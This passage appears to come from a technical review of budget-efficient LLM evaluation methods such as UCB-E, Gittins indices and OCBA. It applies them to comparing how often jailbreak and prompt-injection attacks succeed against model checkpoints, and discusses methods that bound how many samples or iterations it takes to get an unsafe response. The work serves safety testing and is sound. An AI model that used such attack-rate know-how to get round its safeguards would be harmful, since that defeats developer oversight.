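One baseline tested random pairs of candidate and question. Another ran each randomly chosen question on every candidate, which amounts to equal testing with shared prompts. On AlpacaEval without GPT-4 Turbo, the adaptive methods succeeded in all 50 repetitions with 8% of all possible tests, or about 9,900, while the baselines needed 80–90%. A full evaluation of those 153 models would cost almost $800, so the adaptive methods would save roughly $700. Across all six problems, the adaptive methods needed between just under 5% and more than 20% of the tests to succeed in every repetition.

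The scoring was lenient because near-ties with the best candidate also counted as correct. One version accepted any candidate within one percentage point of the best, so choosing B instead of A would count as correct.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a variant, UCB-E-LRF, that predicts missing results. It uses low-rank factorization, which in its simplest form estimates one strength for each candidate and one difficulty for each question, then multiplies them. UCB-E-LRF fits 64 such factorizations to slightly different subsets of the data and tests the question on which their predictions differ most. The share of the full evaluation it needed was about 10 percentage points smaller than plain UCB-E's on the hardest problems, but 2 to 3 points larger on easier ones.

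Predicting results this way is probably less useful in red-teaming. If 98% of attacks fail, there is little data for learning which prompts are effective, and if every prompt works equally often, there are no differences between prompts to learn.

### Gittins indices: weighing each test against its price

UCB-E needs a budget fixed in advance and treats every test as equally expensive. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) removes both restrictions. Its method, GittinsEval, gives each candidate a Gittins index, a number that measures how worthwhile it is to keep testing it.

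Suppose an evaluator is testing one candidate and has an alternative whose score is known. The evaluator can accept the alternative now, or pay for another batch of questions and then decide again. The index is the lowest alternative score at which the evaluator should stop testing. A candidate's index is higher when its estimated score is high, when that score is uncertain or when its tests are cheap.

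The calculation is simplest when only one batch remains. Let s be the candidate's estimated score, δ the standard deviation of the change that the batch would make to that estimate, and c the price of the batch in the same units. The index α then solves

δ[φ(z) − zΦ(−z)] = c, where z = (α − s)/δ

The left side is the expected gain from discovering that the candidate beats the alternative. It has the same form as the expected loss in OCBA-EOC. If the estimate is 70%, δ is 5 percentage points and the penalty for running the batch is 0.1 points, the index is about 78%. If the penalty is a full point, the index falls to 72.5%. When more batches remain, a computer works backwards from the last batch and stores the answers in a table.

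GittinsEval tests the unfinished candidate with the highest index. It signals a stop when the highest index overall belongs to a candidate that has answered every question. Xie and colleagues prove that this procedure is optimal under their statistical model if the evaluator may choose only fully tested candidates. In practice, their method recommends the candidate with the highest estimated score minus one standard deviation, even if that candidate is only partly tested. The proof does not cover the choice of a partly tested candidate.

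They compared GittinsEval with UCB-E and other methods on 103 to 152 candidates from the same three benchmarks. They also used the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, with 1,500 model-prompt combinations per subject. Each method had a budget of 10% of a full evaluation. They measured simple regret, which is the best candidate's score minus the recommended candidate's score.

GittinsEval often brought regret close to zero at 1–2% of the cost of a full evaluation, and it typically signaled to stop at 1–10%. With small budgets, it generally matched or beat UCB-E on the first three benchmarks and had a clearer advantage on MMLU. However, a simpler Bayesian method performed about as well on GSM8K and PIQA when all tests cost the same, and two methods that search across configurations sometimes did better on MMLU subjects with few questions.

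The 2026 comparison shows that UCB-E can be improved on when tests are few, and it adds a stopping rule. However, the drop from 5–20% of a full evaluation to 1–2% overstates the progress, because near-zero regret and a perfect record of choosing a top candidate are different targets. The low-rank variant was also at a disadvantage with very small budgets because it spent its first 5% on random tests.

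The results also depend on some advance knowledge. The stronger version of GittinsEval starts from an estimate of each benchmark's difficulty, which Xie and colleagues took from the same results they used for the comparison. They also used these benchmarks to help choose the price setting. A developer would have to get both the difficulty estimates and the price setting from earlier models.

The price setting would need to change for red-teaming. When all tests cost the same, one test is set as worth 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. Choosing between A and B at random would lose half a point on average, so even knowing for certain which is better would be worth only 50 tests.

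The assumed variance would also need to change. GittinsEval gives every success-or-failure test a variance of 0.25, the highest possible. This prevents the clean-record problem but greatly overstates the noise when successes are rare. After 400 trials on A, the method would estimate the standard error of A's success rate at about 2.5 percentage points, when the true value is 0.7. A developer could assume a lower variance based on earlier models, but if it was too low, the method would understate the uncertainty.

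### OCBA as a baseline for choosing prompts

Unlike those two studies, *Budgeted Prompt-Set Expansion and Refinement for Language Models via Simulation Optimization* tested OCBA, using it as a baseline in a search for the prompt that best helps Claude 3.5 Sonnet detect credit card fraud. Each call to the model covered ten transactions and produced an F1 score, which combines the share of frauds the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The paper's method, M-UCB, represents each prompt as a list of numbers and learns from the scores of similar prompts. The other two baselines, expected value of information and knowledge gradient, choose tests by how much each test is likely to improve the final decision.

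The table gives the average F1 score of the selected prompt.

| Prompts | Calls | M-UCB | OCBA | Expected value of information | Knowledge gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 250 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 250 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 250 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

OCBA beat the other two baselines in all 16 combinations of prompt count and call budget. With 20 prompts, it also scored 0.01 higher than M-UCB at every budget, a lead of less than half the standard deviation of the results. With 100 or more prompts, M-UCB always did better. With 250 calls, OCBA could not test each of 500 prompts even once, so it chose from a random subset.

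The 20-prompt problem most closely resembles choosing among five checkpoints, and OCBA's result there is encouraging. But the comparison left out equal allocation, so it cannot show whether OCBA's unequal shares helped. An F1 score for ten transactions also carries more information than the result of one attack trial, so OCBA had better data for estimating variances.

*LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* does compare allocation by estimated variance with an equal split. Its method asks an AI judge to score a response more often when that response's scores vary more. On HelpSteer2, a collection of rated responses, the largest estimation error was well below that of uniform allocation. However, the method aims to score every response accurately, so for the five checkpoints it would give the most trials to E, as optstop would.

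### Dividing a budget among attacks

Other work divides a budget among attacks or prompts on a single model. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts a lower bound on how many responses a model must generate to a given prompt before one is unsafe, with a statistical guarantee on how often the bound holds. *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (Feldman and Romano, 2026) introduces DAPRO, a method for dynamic budgets in multi-turn conversations.

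Many runs end before the model gives an unsafe response. If a run stops after 25 safe responses, the result is what statisticians call censored: the evaluator knows only that it would take more than 25 responses to get an unsafe one. Davidov and colleagues note that unsafe responses from a well-aligned model may be too rare to appear within any feasible budget.

Whether the predictions can be checked depends on how the evaluator divides the budget. Suppose the budget averages 25 responses per prompt, and the predicted bound for one prompt is 250. A naive method draws each prompt's response limit at random from a geometric distribution with a mean of 25, so the chance that the limit reaches 250 is about 1 in 26,000. If the evaluator instead skips the prompt 90% of the time and otherwise runs it for up to 250 responses, the average is still at most 25 responses, but the chance of checking the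 bound is 1 in 10.

Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, use this second approach in a method called PROBE, which predicts how many steps an AI agent will need to finish a task. To correct for the tasks it skips, PROBE divides each observed error by the probability of running that task. An error on a task with a one-in-ten chance of being run therefore counts as ten, which makes the estimated error rate right on average. As results arrive, PROBE also adjusts its predictions for later tasks and the probability of running each one.

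PROBE guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the share of correct bounds over a series of tasks is at least a target minus a margin calculated from its results. In tests on software repair, medical document retrieval and instruction following, PROBE came close to its 90% target with tighter bounds than a calibrated baseline. In the instruction-following test, both methods used about the same budget, an average of 25 steps per task, so PROBE improved the predictions without reducing the number of steps.

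These methods could help a developer find out how long a particular checkpoint withstands attack, but they don't directly show which of two checkpoints is safer. If the lower bound is higher for checkpoint A than for checkpoint B, A may last longer, or the prediction for B may just be more conservative. Lotan and colleagues warn that their guarantees depend on a reliable judge and do not certify that a system is safe.

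Searching for failures can also distort a comparison. In the earlier example where 80% of attacks are jailbreaks, A is safer than B overall, but prompt injections succeed against A 6% of the time. A method that tries to find as many failures as possible would soon run mostly prompt injections on A, and A's observed rate would approach 6%. B's would stay near 3% because both types of attack work equally well on B. The developer could correct this by weighting each type of attack by its share of real attacks, provided the search still ran enough jailbreaks to measure their success rate.

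### How much five checkpoints could save

The large savings in these studies come mainly from having so many candidates. Testing 122 configurations on 1,000 questions takes 122,000 tests, and 1–2% of that is still 10 to 20 tests per configuration. Testing five checkpoints on 400 prompts takes only 2,000 trials, and 1% of that would be four trials per checkpoint. In the worked example, an ideal split could save at most about 60% of the trials in the long run.

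Correct answers on ordinary benchmarks are also much more common than successful attacks. To separate models with accuracies of 70% and 75% by two standard errors, an evaluator needs about 640 questions per model. For checkpoints with attack success rates of 0.3% and 0.6%, the developer needs about 4,000 trials on each. Attacks succeed twice as often on the second checkpoint, but adaptive testing still has far fewer successes to use than it has correct answers on a benchmark.

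The benchmark experiments also replayed a fixed table of results, with one score for each candidate on each question. Once a method has revealed every score, no uncertainty remains about the answer. But an attack prompt may work on one run and fail on the next, so the developer would still be uncertain after trying every prompt. The tables also don't represent attackers who learn from earlier attempts.

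With five checkpoints, simpler changes to the test, such as giving every checkpoint the same prompts, can reduce errors more than adaptive testing does. Dividing the budget with UCB-E gives a summed pairwise error of about 15%, which is higher than that of equal testing with shared prompts at either of the correlations considered earlier. This is because UCB-E draws prompts separately for each checkpoint and so loses much of the benefit of sharing them.

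Adaptive testing becomes more attractive as the number of checkpoints grows. One of the training runs that Chang and colleagues studied produced 31 checkpoints. If a developer divided 2,000 trials equally among that many, each would get about 65, and B would look safer than A about 36% of the time, compared with 18% with five checkpoints. If most of the 31 were as easy to attack as E, the developer could drop them early and use the remaining trials to compare the safest few.
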